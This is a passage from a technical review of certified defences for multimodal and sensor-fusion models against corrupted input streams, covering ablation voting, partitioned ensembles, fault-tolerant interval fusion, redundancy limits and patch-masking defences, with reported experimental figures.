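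For equal budgets, this advantage most likely arises because 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels make a better input than 5,000 of each, and so lead to more consistent votes. The overlap cannot explain it. The two images have the same number of pixels, so the merged list takes about 5,000 from each, and with unlimited votes it can certify up to 32 altered pixels per image, while MMCert can certify 31. The copies from the merged list also vary little, because the number of colour pixels rarely differs from 5,000 by more than about 100.

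The design of the base model supports this. The model, *SNE-RoadSeg* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020), is a road-detection network that turns the depth image into a map of surface directions, because a road is roughly a plane and its points all face the same way. The network finds these directions by comparing the depths on either side of each pixel. When only one depth pixel in 466 is visible, an average ablated copy of the image has about two places where both horizontal neighbours are present. Training on ablated images may teach the network to use isolated depth values in some other way, but it can hardly compute surface directions from them.

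There is again no published figure for the loss of clean accuracy, since MMCert's results appear as curves without a stated value at zero budget. Fan and colleagues report an F-score of 96.75% for the undefended network on the official KITTI benchmark, with 96.90% precision and 96.61% recall. That benchmark uses a separate set of 290 test images whose labels are not public, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the network's performance when given every pixel.

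### At most 35 colour pixels

If the attacker changes only the colour image, the overlap on KITTI stays above one half for up to 35 altered pixels. This is the maximum for any base model and any number of votes. It is less than 0.01% of the image, so a printed patch has to be small or far away to stay within it. The maximum for depth pixels alone is higher, at 322, because each copy includes so few of them.

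With 100 votes, the limit is even lower, because the first pixel in the Holm–Bonferroni procedure must pass at an error probability of about two in a billion. If it fails, no pixel in the image gets a certificate. By the standard bounds, even pixels with unanimous votes pass this test only when at most 19 colour pixels are altered, or at most 17 pixels in each image. A thousand votes would raise these limits to 33 and 30.

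### Choosing how much to show of each stream

The merged list has a single sampling rate, while MMCert lets the defender protect one stream at the expense of another. On KITTI, Wang and colleagues varied how a total of 10,000 sampled pixels was split between colour and depth. When the attacker could alter equal numbers of colour and depth pixels, the splits performed about equally well. When the attacker could alter more depth pixels, the splits with fewer depth pixels did better, and their advantage grew with the imbalance. Wang and colleagues advise sampling less from the stream that is easier to attack, as long as accuracy on clean inputs doesn't suffer.

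The overlap alone predicts the same pattern. The table shows the largest budgets that each split could certify with unlimited votes.

| Colour and depth pixels kept | Equal budgets (colour + depth) | Four depth pixels altered per colour pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 + 5,000 | 32 + 32 | 12 + 48 |
| 7,500 + 2,500 | 32 + 32 | 18 + 72 |
| 9,000 + 1,000 | 31 + 31 | 24 + 96 |

The advice is harder to follow when the stream that is easiest to attack is also the most informative. Wang and colleagues note that the camera is considered easier to compromise than a self-driving car's other sensors. Keeping 9,000 colour and 1,000 depth pixels suits an attacker who mostly alters depth. For attackers who alter more colour pixels, they kept 4,000 colour and 6,000 depth pixels, which raises the ceiling for colour pixels alone from 35 to 80. Keeping only 1,000 colour pixels would raise it to 322, but the base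 model would have to find the road using only one in every 466 colour pixels.

The defender has to choose the k_i before seeing the input, since they are part of the voted model and a different choice could produce a different answer. Changing them does not necessarily require retraining. The base models in both experiments were trained on samples of 0% to 5% of each stream, so the defender can try several splits on validation data with the same network.

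Samples can be smaller when a stream contains more repetition. Five frames from a 3.6-second clip of a face will often show the emotion, and neighbouring road pixels look much alike. Sampling can fail completely when the answer depends on a few specific elements in both streams. Delattre and colleagues tested an MMCert-style scheme on memes that are offensive only when picture and text are combined, and it certified none of them.

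### No certificate for a stream that is wholly corrupted

If an attacker takes over the camera and replaces all 108 image frames of a clip, the five image frames in every copy are false. The overlap of the image stream, C(0, 5)/C(108, 5), is then zero, and so is the total, because the overlaps are multiplied. This is true even if the entire soundtrack is genuine and the base model might recognise the emotion from the voice alone, because the proof has to allow for a base model that gives the wrong answer whenever its input contains even one corrupted element.

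The certificate disappears long before the whole stream is corrupted. With the audio untouched, altering 13 image frames leaves an overlap of 0.52, and altering 14 reduces it to 0.49. Once 104 frames are altered, every copy includes at least one of them, because fewer than five unaltered frames remain.

Depending on how a scheme counts elements, a small physical change can count as corruption of a whole stream. In the emotion clips, each element is a complete image frame. Replacing one frame entirely corrupts one element, but a small sticker on the actor's cheek appears in all 108 frames and so corrupts 108. The scheme therefore suits brief disturbances, such as a flash or a transmission fault, much better than anything that stays in view. If the scheme counted pixels instead, the sticker would corrupt only the pixels it covers, but these would be counted again in every frame, and the certifiable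 limit would still be a small fraction of the total.

Taking more votes, improving the base model or shrinking the sample cannot help as long as the sample contains at least one element of the corrupted stream. Setting k_i = 0 makes that stream's overlap one under any attack, but then the model never uses the stream. MMCert fixes the k_i for all copies, so each stream appears either in every copy or in none. To use a camera and still withstand its complete corruption, a voting scheme needs some copies that include the camera and others that leave it out.

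## Voting over whole streams

The simplest way to keep the camera out of some votes is to train a separate model for each stream. A model that receives only LiDAR data gives the same answer whatever an attacker does to the camera, so even a completely false camera image can change only one vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove a guarantee for such ensembles. They designed their method, feature partition aggregation, for attackers who alter individual features, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a table, but the proof also holds when each model receives a complete stream.

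### Half the lead, rounded down

The developer divides the features into non-overlapping groups and trains one submodel on each. For a given input, each submodel votes for a label using only the features in its group, and the label with the most votes is the final prediction.

An altered feature reaches exactly one submodel. At worst, that submodel switches from the leading label A to the runner-up B, which reduces A's lead by two. A therefore stays ahead as long as the number of altered features is no more than

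r = ⌊(votes for A − votes for B) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If A would lose a tie against B, the defender subtracts one from the lead before halving it. For example, if 25 submodels cast 17 votes for A, six for B and two for other labels, r is 5. Five switched votes leave A ahead by 12 to 11.

Each group's submodel has only one vote, so an attacker gains nothing by altering more features in the same group. A certificate for r altered features therefore also holds when every feature in r groups is altered.

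The vote counts are exact, so the certificate carries no statistical risk. However, the largest corruption it can certify is smaller than with randomized ablation when each vote uses the same share of the input. With about 25 of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image per vote, ablation could certify up to 27 altered pixels, while an ensemble of 40 submodels could certify at most 20. The votes in feature partition aggregation are more often right because each submodel always receives the same pixel positions and can specialise in them, whereas ablation's base model must handle any random selection. At these settings, the ensemble classifies 75% of the clean images correctly and ablation 68%.

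### A run-off between the two leading labels

In a simple count, a submodel that votes for a third label adds nothing to A's total, even if it ranks A a close second. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also use a two-round election, which Rezaei and colleagues devised to defend against false training data. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every submodel votes for whichever of these two it scores higher.

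Suppose five submodels vote A, A, A, B and C, and the last two both rank A second. If an attacker switches one vote from A to B, the simple count becomes a 2–2 tie, which A may lose. In a run-off between A and B, the submodel that voted for C supports A, so A wins 3–2. No other change to a single submodel defeats A in the run-off, so the run-off certifies A against the corruption of any one submodel, which the simple count may not do.

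An attacker can beat a run-off by pushing A out of the top two or by getting a rival into the second round to defeat A. The defender calculates how many submodels each route requires and certifies the number that is safe against both. The new rule needs no retraining and raised the median certified budget from 11 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

### When the attacker also controls the training data

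Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a sensor network in which each column of a data set comes from a different sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every training example and every later input. Randomized ablation offers no protection here, because its base model learns from all the columns, so false training data could change its answer on any ablated copy of an input. Certified defences against false training examples also fail, because they typically tolerate changes to less than 1% of the examples and this attacker can change all of them.

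Each separate submodel learns only from its own columns and the labels. Training is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same submodel, and the submodels that do not use the corrupted sensor are identical with and without the attack. The attacker can therefore take at most one vote from A, whether by falsifying the sensor's training data, its later readings or both.

For 41.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, an ensemble of 180 submodels is guaranteed to answer correctly even if an attacker chooses 25 pixel positions and alters them in the test image and in all 50,000 training images, a total of 1.25 million training pixels. Clean accuracy is 56.4% at nearly the same setting, with 185 submodels.

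The idea comes from Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), which divides the rows of the training table, rather than the columns, among the submodels. The scheme withstands a limited number of false training examples but gives no guarantee for inputs that an attacker alters after training.

Dividing the columns does not protect against false labels. All submodels learn from the same labels, so a single false one could in principle change every vote, and the main theorem assumes that the labels are genuine. Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a version that divides the labels among the submodels. Each submodel treats the examples outside its share as unlabelled, so a false label can change only one vote, but every submodel has fewer labels to learn from.

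Multimodal developers could also lose the training guarantee by using pretrained encoders. They often start from encoders trained on paired data, such as images and captions. False captions in that data could affect the image encoder, and one corrupted stream would then reach several submodels. The guarantee for inputs altered after training would still hold.

### Larger certificates and what they cost

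Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with randomized ablation, certified using Jia and colleagues' improved analysis, on two image datasets and two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 °C of the true temperature for Weather, or within 15% of the sale price for Ames, which contains house sales in an American town. For both tabular datasets, the ensemble outputs the median of its submodels' predictions. The median stays below an upper limit as long as more than half of the predictions do, so certifying the median is the same as certifying a vote between two options.

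| Data (number of features) | Partition: median budget | Partition: clean accuracy | Ablation: median budget | Ablation: clean accuracy | Single undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,024) | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% | 95.4% |
| MNIST (784) | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| Weather (128) | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% | 92.6% |
| Ames (352) | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% | 88.1% |

These settings have the largest median budgets, but they lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's clean accuracy is 33 percentage points below that of a single undefended model. With fewer submodels, the ensemble can match ablation's median of ten pixels with a clean accuracy of 75.0%, about ten points higher than ablation's. In the same comparison on MNIST, clean accuracy is 96.1% for the ensemble and 93.1% for ablation.

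The choice of model explains part of feature partition aggregation's advantage over ablation on the two tables. Feature partition aggregation works with any submodel, and Hammoudeh and Lowd used decision trees. Ablation needs a model that can learn from inputs with missing features, so they used linear models for it. When they also used linear submodels in feature partition aggregation, its best median fell from four features to three on Weather, with 76.2% clean accuracy, and from three to two on Ames, with 66.6%. Both are still higher than ablation's median of one.

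The ensemble certifies an input much faster than ablation because it runs each submodel once, while ablation runs its base model 100,000 times. A CIFAR-10 image takes 7.3 milliseconds with 115 submodels, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation. The speedup is largest on Weather, where 21 small tree models are about 3,100 times as fast as ablation. However, the ensemble takes longer to train on images. The 115 CIFAR-10 submodels took 17 hours on one desktop computer, about ten times as long as ablation's single model, though developers can train them in parallel.

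Clean accuracy falls steadily as the number of submodels grows, because each one receives less of the input. The certified budget grows at first, because the attacker must change more votes, and then shrinks as the votes become unreliable. The table shows results with run-off voting.

| Submodels | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: median budget | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: median budget |
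|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 2 | 99.5% | 2 |
| 25 | 78.6% | 8 | 96.1% | 10 |
| 40 | 75.0% | 10 | 91.3% | 11 |
| 70 | 67.5% | 11 | 85.9% | 11 |
| 105 | 63.6% | 12 | 74.5% | 8 |

When each of 1,024 submodels receives only one pixel, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 35.5%. On Weather, when each of 127 submodels receives about one feature, accuracy is 23.4%, barely better than the 21.9% achieved by always predicting the median temperature of the training data.

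Some of the loss comes from separating features that are informative only in combination, so it matters how the developer divides them. On images, Hammoudeh and Lowd got the best results by giving each submodel evenly spaced pixels, which form a coarse version of the whole picture. With 25 submodels on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over a random division. Giving each submodel a solid patch of the image did much worse than a random division, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and patches at the edge often miss the object.

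A defender who expects whole-stream corruption does not have this freedom. All camera data have to go to the same submodel, even if that leaves another submodel with a much less informative sensor. If 40 submodels each received a few camera pixels and a few LiDAR points, an attacker who took over the camera would corrupt all 40. The accuracies above are therefore a poor guide to how an ensemble with one model per sensor would perform. A camera model that receives a complete image could do far better than one that receives 25 pixels, while a model that receives only radar might do badly.

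### Two, three and five streams

Giving each vote a single stream is the k = 1 case of a more general scheme. The defender could apply randomized ablation to the T streams, keeping k of them in each copy and hiding the others completely. There are only C(T, k) ways to choose k streams, which is at most ten when there are five streams, so the defender can run the base model on every copy and count the votes exactly.

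Counting every copy removes the risk of a false certificate. At a risk of 0.1% per decision, a car that makes ten decisions a second could otherwise receive up to 36 false certificates an hour on average.

With streams as the elements, the ablation bound makes the answer A safe from s corrupted streams if

votes for A − votes for B > 2 × [C(T, k) − C(T−s, k)].

The expression in square brackets is the number of votes that the attacker can change. A brief literature search found no published scheme that hides whole sensors or modalities of a multimodal model and certifies the vote. The table below applies Levine and Feizi's theorem to small numbers of streams. Its entries are calculated, not measured, and assume that A loses any tie.

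| Streams, T | Kept per copy, k | Corrupted, s | Copies | Votes the attacker can change | Closest vote with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3–0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4–1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5–0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 10–0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 | none |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 6 | none |

With only two streams, the clean stream can never outvote the corrupted one. If the camera and LiDAR models disagree, the vote is tied, and there is no way to tell from the count which model is wrong. A tie-breaking rule can protect one answer but leaves the others vulnerable. For example, if a car brakes whenever the two models disagree, an attacker who controls one stream cannot overturn a unanimous vote to brake, but can overturn a unanimous vote to drive on and so stop the car at will.

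With three streams, the answer survives one corrupted stream only if all three models agree beforehand. With five, it survives even if one model is wrong on an uncorrupted stream, because corrupting one stream can reduce a 4–1 vote only to 3–2. A run-off can also certify a 3–1–1 vote if the two dissenting models rank the leading answer second, as in the earlier example.

Voting over five streams instead of three considerably raises certified accuracy against one corrupted stream. Suppose each single-stream model is right for 90% of inputs and the models make their mistakes independently. With three streams, the vote is right for 97% of inputs, but certified accuracy is only 73% because all three models must be right. With five streams, the vote is right for 99%, and certified accuracy is 92% because only four models must be right. Real sensors would do worse, since their mistakes often have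 a common cause, such as heavy rain, which affects both cameras and LiDAR.

The streams counted in T must also be ones that an attacker has to corrupt separately. Two cameras whose images pass through the same hacked computer count as one stream. If the LiDAR software uses the camera image to colour its points, a model that receives those points depends on both sensors, so a false camera image can change its vote too.

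### Letting each vote use more than one stream

With k = 1, each stream must contain enough information to answer the question by itself. This is realistic for inputs such as those in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, whose video, sound and text all concern the same subject. The offensive memes in Delattre and colleagues' experiments do not meet this requirement, because no single-stream model can recognise them. With k = 2, one model can receive both a meme's picture and its text.

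The drawback is that each stream now takes part in more votes. Each stream appears in a share k/T of all copies, so with five streams the share rises from one fifth to two fifths when k goes from 1 to 2. One corrupted stream can then change four votes out of ten, so a result has a certificate only if the vote is ten to none, or at least nine to one if A wins ties. If k is half of T or more, no certificate is possible even for one corrupted stream. *Deep Partition Aggregation* similarly rejects an existing type of ensemble because one false element would affect half of its members.

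In the 90% example, at least four of the five single-stream models were right on 92% of inputs. To reach the same certified accuracy with k = 2, all ten models must be right on the same 92% of inputs. If their mistakes were independent, each would need an accuracy of 99.2%. Models that share streams tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, which lowers this requirement, but the two-stream models must still be much more accurate than the single-stream models to compensate for the weaker proof.

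Overlap between the groups brings little benefit by itself. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving each pixel to 40 submodels instead of one, with each submodel still receiving a twenty-fifth of the image. Certified accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.7% against one altered pixel but fell from 14.2% to 12.7% against 12. Evenly spaced groups without overlap did better than either arrangement, with 76.1% and 25.0%. A larger k is therefore worth using only if the additional stream makes each vote considerably more reliable.

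### Votes over messages from other agents

The closest published scheme is for agents, such as drones, that act on messages from one another, where each message corresponds to a stream. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who can replace fewer than half of the messages an agent receives with anything.

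In one simulation, nine agents search for food and tell one another what their short-range sensors detect, so each agent receives eight messages. A base policy, a network that chooses actions, takes two of these messages and the agent's own observations as input. The agent runs this policy on each of the 28 possible pairs of messages and takes the action with the most votes. Every vote depends on the agent's own observations, so the guarantee does not cover attacks on its sensors.

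If two messages are false, 13 of the 28 pairs contain at least one of them, so an action with 14 or more votes must have the support of at least one pair of genuine messages. Sun and colleagues certify this support, which is a weaker guarantee than an unchanged answer because the attacker may still be able to change the action to another that some genuine pair recommends. To prove that the action cannot change at all, the agent would need all 28 votes.

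The usefulness of the weaker promise depends on how much the genuine pairs disagree. If one pair recommends passing an obstacle on the left and another on the right, both actions may be safe. But if one recommends braking and another accelerating, the attacker may be able to choose the dangerous action.

For continuous quantities such as speed, the agent takes the median of the 28 recommendations. The 15 genuine pairs are a majority, so the median lies within the range of their recommendations. If these range from 40 to 50 miles per hour, the agent's speed will be between 40 and 50.

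Sun and colleagues tested the agents against attackers that had learned by trial and error which false messages do the most harm. With one or two false messages, the voting agents earned about the same reward as without an attack. Undefended agents did much worse, sometimes worse than agents that received no messages. Adversarial training against two such attackers brought no improvement.

In the experiments, agents that used more messages per vote (a larger k) earned more when nobody attacked them, because each decision drew on more information, but they lost more of that reward when two messages were false. Two messages per vote is the largest number for which most subsets in this simulation contain no false messages. With three, only 20 of the 56 possible subsets would be free of false messages, and the guarantee for the median would no longer hold.

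## Fault-tolerant sensor fusion, and how much redundancy a guarantee needs

Control engineers proved guarantees that hold when some sensors give completely false readings decades before anyone certified a neural network. Their task was easier in one respect, because several sensors often measure the same physical quantity, such as a temperature or a distance, and a program can compare their readings directly. The proofs lead to a limit on how many corrupted sensors any system can tolerate, and the limit also applies to multimodal classifiers.

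### Fusing intervals

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) represents each sensor reading as an interval of possible values. If a thermometer accurate to within half a degree reads 20, its interval is [19.5, 20.5]. A sensor is correct if its interval contains the true value.

Suppose each of n sensors reports an interval for the same quantity, and at most f of the sensors are wrong. The true value then lies in at least n − f of the intervals. Marzullo's algorithm finds the smallest and largest points that lie in at least n − f intervals and outputs the whole range between them, which therefore contains the true value whatever the wrong sensors report. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, confirmed the proof with PVS, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

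For example, suppose three sensors measure the distance to the car in front, in metres. Two correct sensors report [8, 12] and [9, 13], and an attacker makes the third report [12.5, 16.5]. With one fault allowed, the algorithm finds the points that lie in at least two intervals. These are 9 to 12, where the correct readings overlap, and 12.5 to 13, where the false reading overlaps a correct one. The fused interval is [9, 13]. The distance cannot lie between 12 and 12.5, but the algorithm includes this gap so that the output is a single interval.

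The attack has raised the upper end from 12 to 13. No false reading could raise it further, because points above 13 lie outside both correct intervals, so at most one sensor can cover them. If the car averaged the midpoints of the three readings instead, it would get 11.8 metres here, and an attacker could push the average as high as they liked.

The car cannot identify which sensor is false. The readings [8, 12] and [12.5, 16.5] do not overlap, so one of them must be wrong, but it could be either. With a cruder attack, the car could identify the false sensor. If the third sensor reported [14, 18], the fused interval would be [9, 12], and any reading that does not overlap the fused interval must be wrong.

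A small change in a reading can also make the output jump. A false reading that starts at 13 metres gives [9, 13], while one that starts a centimetre higher gives [9, 12]. Rushby generally prefers a fusion rule by Schmid and Schossmaier, which has the same guarantee but changes its output only slightly when the readings change slightly.

### How many wrong sensors the method tolerates

The fused interval always contains the true value if no more than f sensors are wrong, but it may be too wide to be useful. With two sensors, one of which may be wrong, the output has to span both intervals, so a correct [8, 12] and a false [100, 104] give [8, 104].

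Marzullo proves that the fused interval is no wider than some sensor's interval if f is less than half of n. That sensor may be one of the wrong ones, so this bound helps only if there is a known limit on how wide an interval each sensor may report. Without such a limit, f must be less than a third of n, which ensures that the fused interval is no wider than some correct sensor's interval. The table shows how many sensors these conditions require.

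| What the program knows about wrong sensors | Sensors needed for one fault | Sensors needed for two faults |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 |
| The greatest width they can report | 3 | 5 |
| Which sensors they are | 2 | 3 |

In the last case, the program discards the failed sensors and subtracts their number from both n and f. If a diagnostic check found that the third distance sensor had failed, n would be 2, f would be 0, and the output would be [9, 12].

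The sensors also have to fail independently, and f has to be at least the number of sensors that go wrong while the program collects one set of readings. A fault that moves quickly from sensor to sensor can therefore make the algorithm fail even if only one sensor is wrong at any moment.

Safety rules need rewriting when a measurement is an interval. A rule to brake below 10 metres can become a rule to brake if any point of the interval is below 10. The car in the example would brake, perhaps unnecessarily. An attacker who cannot make the fused interval exclude the true distance can still cause unnecessary braking by widening it.

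Ivanov, Pajic and Lee (2016), in *Attack-resilient sensor fusion for safety-critical cyber-physical systems*, study this attacker and test their countermeasures on a ground robot. The attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, reads every message on the vehicle's shared data link and tries to make the fused interval as wide as possible without being detected. To avoid detection, each false reading must have its sensor's usual width and overlap the fused interval, as [12.5, 16.5] does.

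Whatever readings the attacker chooses, the fused interval is no wider than the combined widths of the two widest correct intervals. Ivanov and colleagues also show that corrupting the least precise sensors does not make the worst case worse, because their wide intervals could have fallen in the same places by chance. Corrupting the most precise sensors can produce the worst case possible for a given number of attacked sensors, so designers should protect these first.

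The order in which sensors transmit matters too, because an attacker who transmits last can fit the false readings to the correct ones. Ivanov and colleagues calculated the average width of the fused interval for five sensors with interval widths of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20, two of them attacked. It was 6.7 when the most precise sensors transmitted first and 10.3 when they transmitted last. If there is a known limit on how fast the quantity can change, the program can also carry earlier intervals forward to narrow the current one, and the result is never wider than without them.

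### Why correcting s sensors takes 2s spare ones

Sensors often measure different quantities that depend on the same underlying state, such as a car's position and speed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, ask when a program can recover the state from readings that are partly false. In their model, the state x and the readings y develop as

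x(t+1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

The matrix A describes how the state changes, and C describes what the sensors measure. The attack e(t) is zero for every unattacked sensor and can take any value for up to s attacked ones. The set of attacked sensors stays the same throughout the period. No algorithm can recover the state if two different states could produce the same readings with at most s attacked sensors each.

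Suppose a car drives at a constant speed and has two position sensors and a speedometer. One position sensor shows 0 metres and, a second later, 20. The other shows 10 and then 30. The speedometer shows 20 metres per second. Either the car started at 0 and the second sensor is wrong, or it started at 10 and the first is wrong. The speedometer reading fits both explanations, but a third position sensor would show which one is correct.

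In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) call a system s-sparse observable if, after any s sensors are removed, the remaining ones still determine the state. They show that a program can correct for s attacked sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

The factor of two arises from comparing two explanations of the readings, each with at most s false sensors. All but 2s of the sensors must therefore fit both. If those remaining sensors determine the state, the two explanations describe the same state. If they do not, an attacker can choose two states that produce the same readings on the remaining sensors and divide the other 2s sensors into two halves. When the first state is true, the attacker makes one half report what it would measure in the second. When the second is true, the attacker makes the other half report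 what it would measure in the first, so the full set of readings is the same in both cases.

In the car, removing both position sensors leaves only the speedometer, which cannot show where the car is. More generally, no system can correct attacks on half or more of its sensors, because removing twice that many would leave none. The test is finite but can take many checks. With 20 sensors and s = 3, there are 38,760 sets of six to remove.

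When all sensors measure the same quantity, only one needs to remain after removing twice the number attacked. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) therefore requires N − 2q ≥ 1 for N sensors, q of them attacked, and suggests adding sensors where security is critical. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) relates the condition to coding theory, where a code can correct s errors only if any two valid messages differ in more than 2s places.

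*A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the idea to nonlinear systems, where a set of sensors determines a state if no other state would produce the same readings. The next step is to replace the state with a class label.

### The same limit for classifiers

Suppose an attacker can replace any s of a model's T input streams, and two genuine inputs M and M′ have different labels but agree on at least T − 2s streams. They differ on at most 2s streams, which the attacker divides into two groups of at most s. When the true input is M, the attacker replaces the first group with its contents in M′. When the true input is M′, the attacker replaces the second group with its contents in M. The model receives the same data both times and gives the same answer, which must be wrong for M or M′, so no method can certify the correct label for both.

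For example, suppose the camera and the LiDAR both show a pedestrian in one scene and an empty road in another. An attacker can erase the pedestrian from the LiDAR data in the first scene or add one to the camera image in the second. Either way, the car receives a camera image with a pedestrian and LiDAR data without one.

A defender can therefore correct every attack on s streams only if any T − 2s streams determine the label. In principle, this condition is also sufficient. A defender with a list of all genuine inputs could look for one that differs from the received data in at most s streams. That input and the true one would agree on at least T − 2s streams and so have the same label. But nobody has such a list, and a trained model may miss information in the data.

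Certified detection needs only that any T − s streams determine the label. If two genuine inputs with different labels agree on T − s streams, the attacker can turn one into the other by changing the other s, and the system cannot raise an alarm on the result without also raising one on the genuine input it matches. If no such pair exists, every attack either leaves the label unchanged or produces an input that could not be genuine.

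| Streams, T | Corrupted, s | To correct, the label must follow from | To detect, the label must follow from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no streams at all (impossible) | each stream alone |
| 3 | 1 | each stream alone | any two streams |
| 3 | 2 | impossible | each stream alone |
| 5 | 1 | any three streams | any four streams |
| 5 | 2 | each stream alone | any three streams |

In the pedestrian scenes, the car can detect that its two sensors disagree but not which one is wrong. A system can check for disagreement by running a model on every set of T − s streams and raising an alarm unless all the answers agree. After an attack, at least one of these sets still contains no corrupted stream. If the model is right on every set for the clean input, it is still right on that one, so the system either gives the right answer or raises an alarm.

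The drawback is false alarms. Suppose a camera model and a LiDAR model are each right on 90% of clean inputs and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 81% of clean inputs, so detection is certified for that share, and the system raises an alarm on 18% to 19%. This guarantee is also impossible with only two streams when the label depends on their combination, as with the offensive memes.

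The task is easier if the defender knows in advance which streams an attacker can reach. If the camera is exposed and the LiDAR is not, a model that uses only LiDAR gives a certified answer, even with just two streams. In general, the trusted streams must determine the label by themselves. Every certified answer must stay the same whatever the exposed streams contain, so the camera can improve only uncertified answers.

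A majority vote doesn't always reach the limit in the table. With five streams, correcting one corrupted stream is possible in principle if any three streams determine the label. But a majority vote over all sets of three certifies nothing, as the earlier voting table shows.

### Hiding two regions of an image

A different decision rule can do better. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) developed one for single images in *PatchCleanser*, a defence against an attacker who controls everything inside a small square patch whose location the defender doesn't know. The defender must assume a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it lies.

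The base model classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, the defence outputs that answer. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and has the model classify the image again with that mask in place, adding every possible second mask one at a time. If all these answers match the answer under the first mask alone, the defence outputs that answer. If no mask passes this check, it outputs the majority answer.

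An image has a certificate if the base model classifies it correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. The proof follows from the mask that covers the patch:

- With this mask in place, the patch has no effect, so the answer is correct and stays correct under any second mask. If it differs from the majority, it passes the check.
- Any mask that gives a wrong answer fails the check, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer.
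- A wrong answer cannot be unanimous in the first round, and if the correct answer has the majority, no other answer can replace it.

This is the 2s condition for image regions, with s = 1. The attacker corrupts one region, so the image must remain recognisable with any two regions removed. Certified detection again needs half as much redundancy, because the model only has to be right with any one region masked. The defender can then raise an alarm whenever the model's answers differ between masks.

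On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. That patch contains about 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, while the best ImageNet setting for randomized ablation had a median certified budget of 16 pixels. The comparison favours PatchCleanser because its attacker must keep the altered pixels together. Clean accuracy stays high because every masked copy still shows most of the image. The certificate also carries no statistical risk. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) later trained the base model on the masks that made its predictions worst instead of random ones. With a vision transformer and a 3% patch, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3%.

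The rule applies directly to streams if each mask hides s whole streams. With five streams and one corrupted, an input is certified if the base model is right on all five sets of four streams and all ten sets of three. A majority vote over sets of three could not certify any input in this setting. This is a calculation from the proof rather than a measured result, and the number of inputs that would qualify depends on how much the streams repeat one another.

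### Are real streams redundant enough?

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* provides unusually redundant data. It covers 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or a ticking clock, each of which people can recognise from video, sound or text. Its 255 questions each ask for a fact about a subject, such as how many strings a guitar has, and offer one correct answer, three wrong ones and an option to abstain. The benchmark tests every question with all eight combinations of genuine and swapped streams, once with recorded and once with AI-generated video and sound, for a total of 4,080 test cases.

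When people were shown one stream of recorded material at a time, they recognised the subject in 94.5% of videos, 94.4% of texts and 93.1% of sounds. If their mistakes were independent, all three streams would be recognisable on their own in about 83% of cases. In roughly that share of cases, if one stream were false, the other two could correct it. These figures come from material chosen to be redundant.

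According to the benchmark's human labels, one clean stream was enough in at least 96% of cases. This probably overstates the redundancy, because the answer options help to identify the genuine stream. The wrong options belong to other subjects, of which there are 26, so a randomly swapped stream often points to an answer that is not among the options, whereas an attacker would choose a stream that points to one of them.

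Tests without answer options support this explanation. Two versions of Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes all three streams, answered about 66% of the questions correctly with clean inputs but only about 6% with two streams swapped. With answer options, they still answered about two thirds correctly after two swaps.

The benchmark also shows that ordinary models make little use of the redundancy they have. The table gives the average accuracy of ten undefended models on the generated material when they answer without step-by-step reasoning.

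| Streams swapped | Streams still genuine | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 90.0% |
| Sound | video, text | 89.3% |
| Video | sound, text | 83.9% |
| Text | video, sound | 70.5% |
| Video and sound | text | 79.6% |
| Sound and text | video | 68.7% |
| Video and text | sound | 36.4% |

The models did better with one genuine text and two false streams than with one false text and two genuine streams. A majority vote over the streams would do the opposite, so the models evidently rely on the text rather than the majority. Their confidence scores also give little warning of errors. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5, the highest of the ten on clean inputs, fell from 96.5% to 70.5% with two streams swapped, while its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Newer systems may do better.

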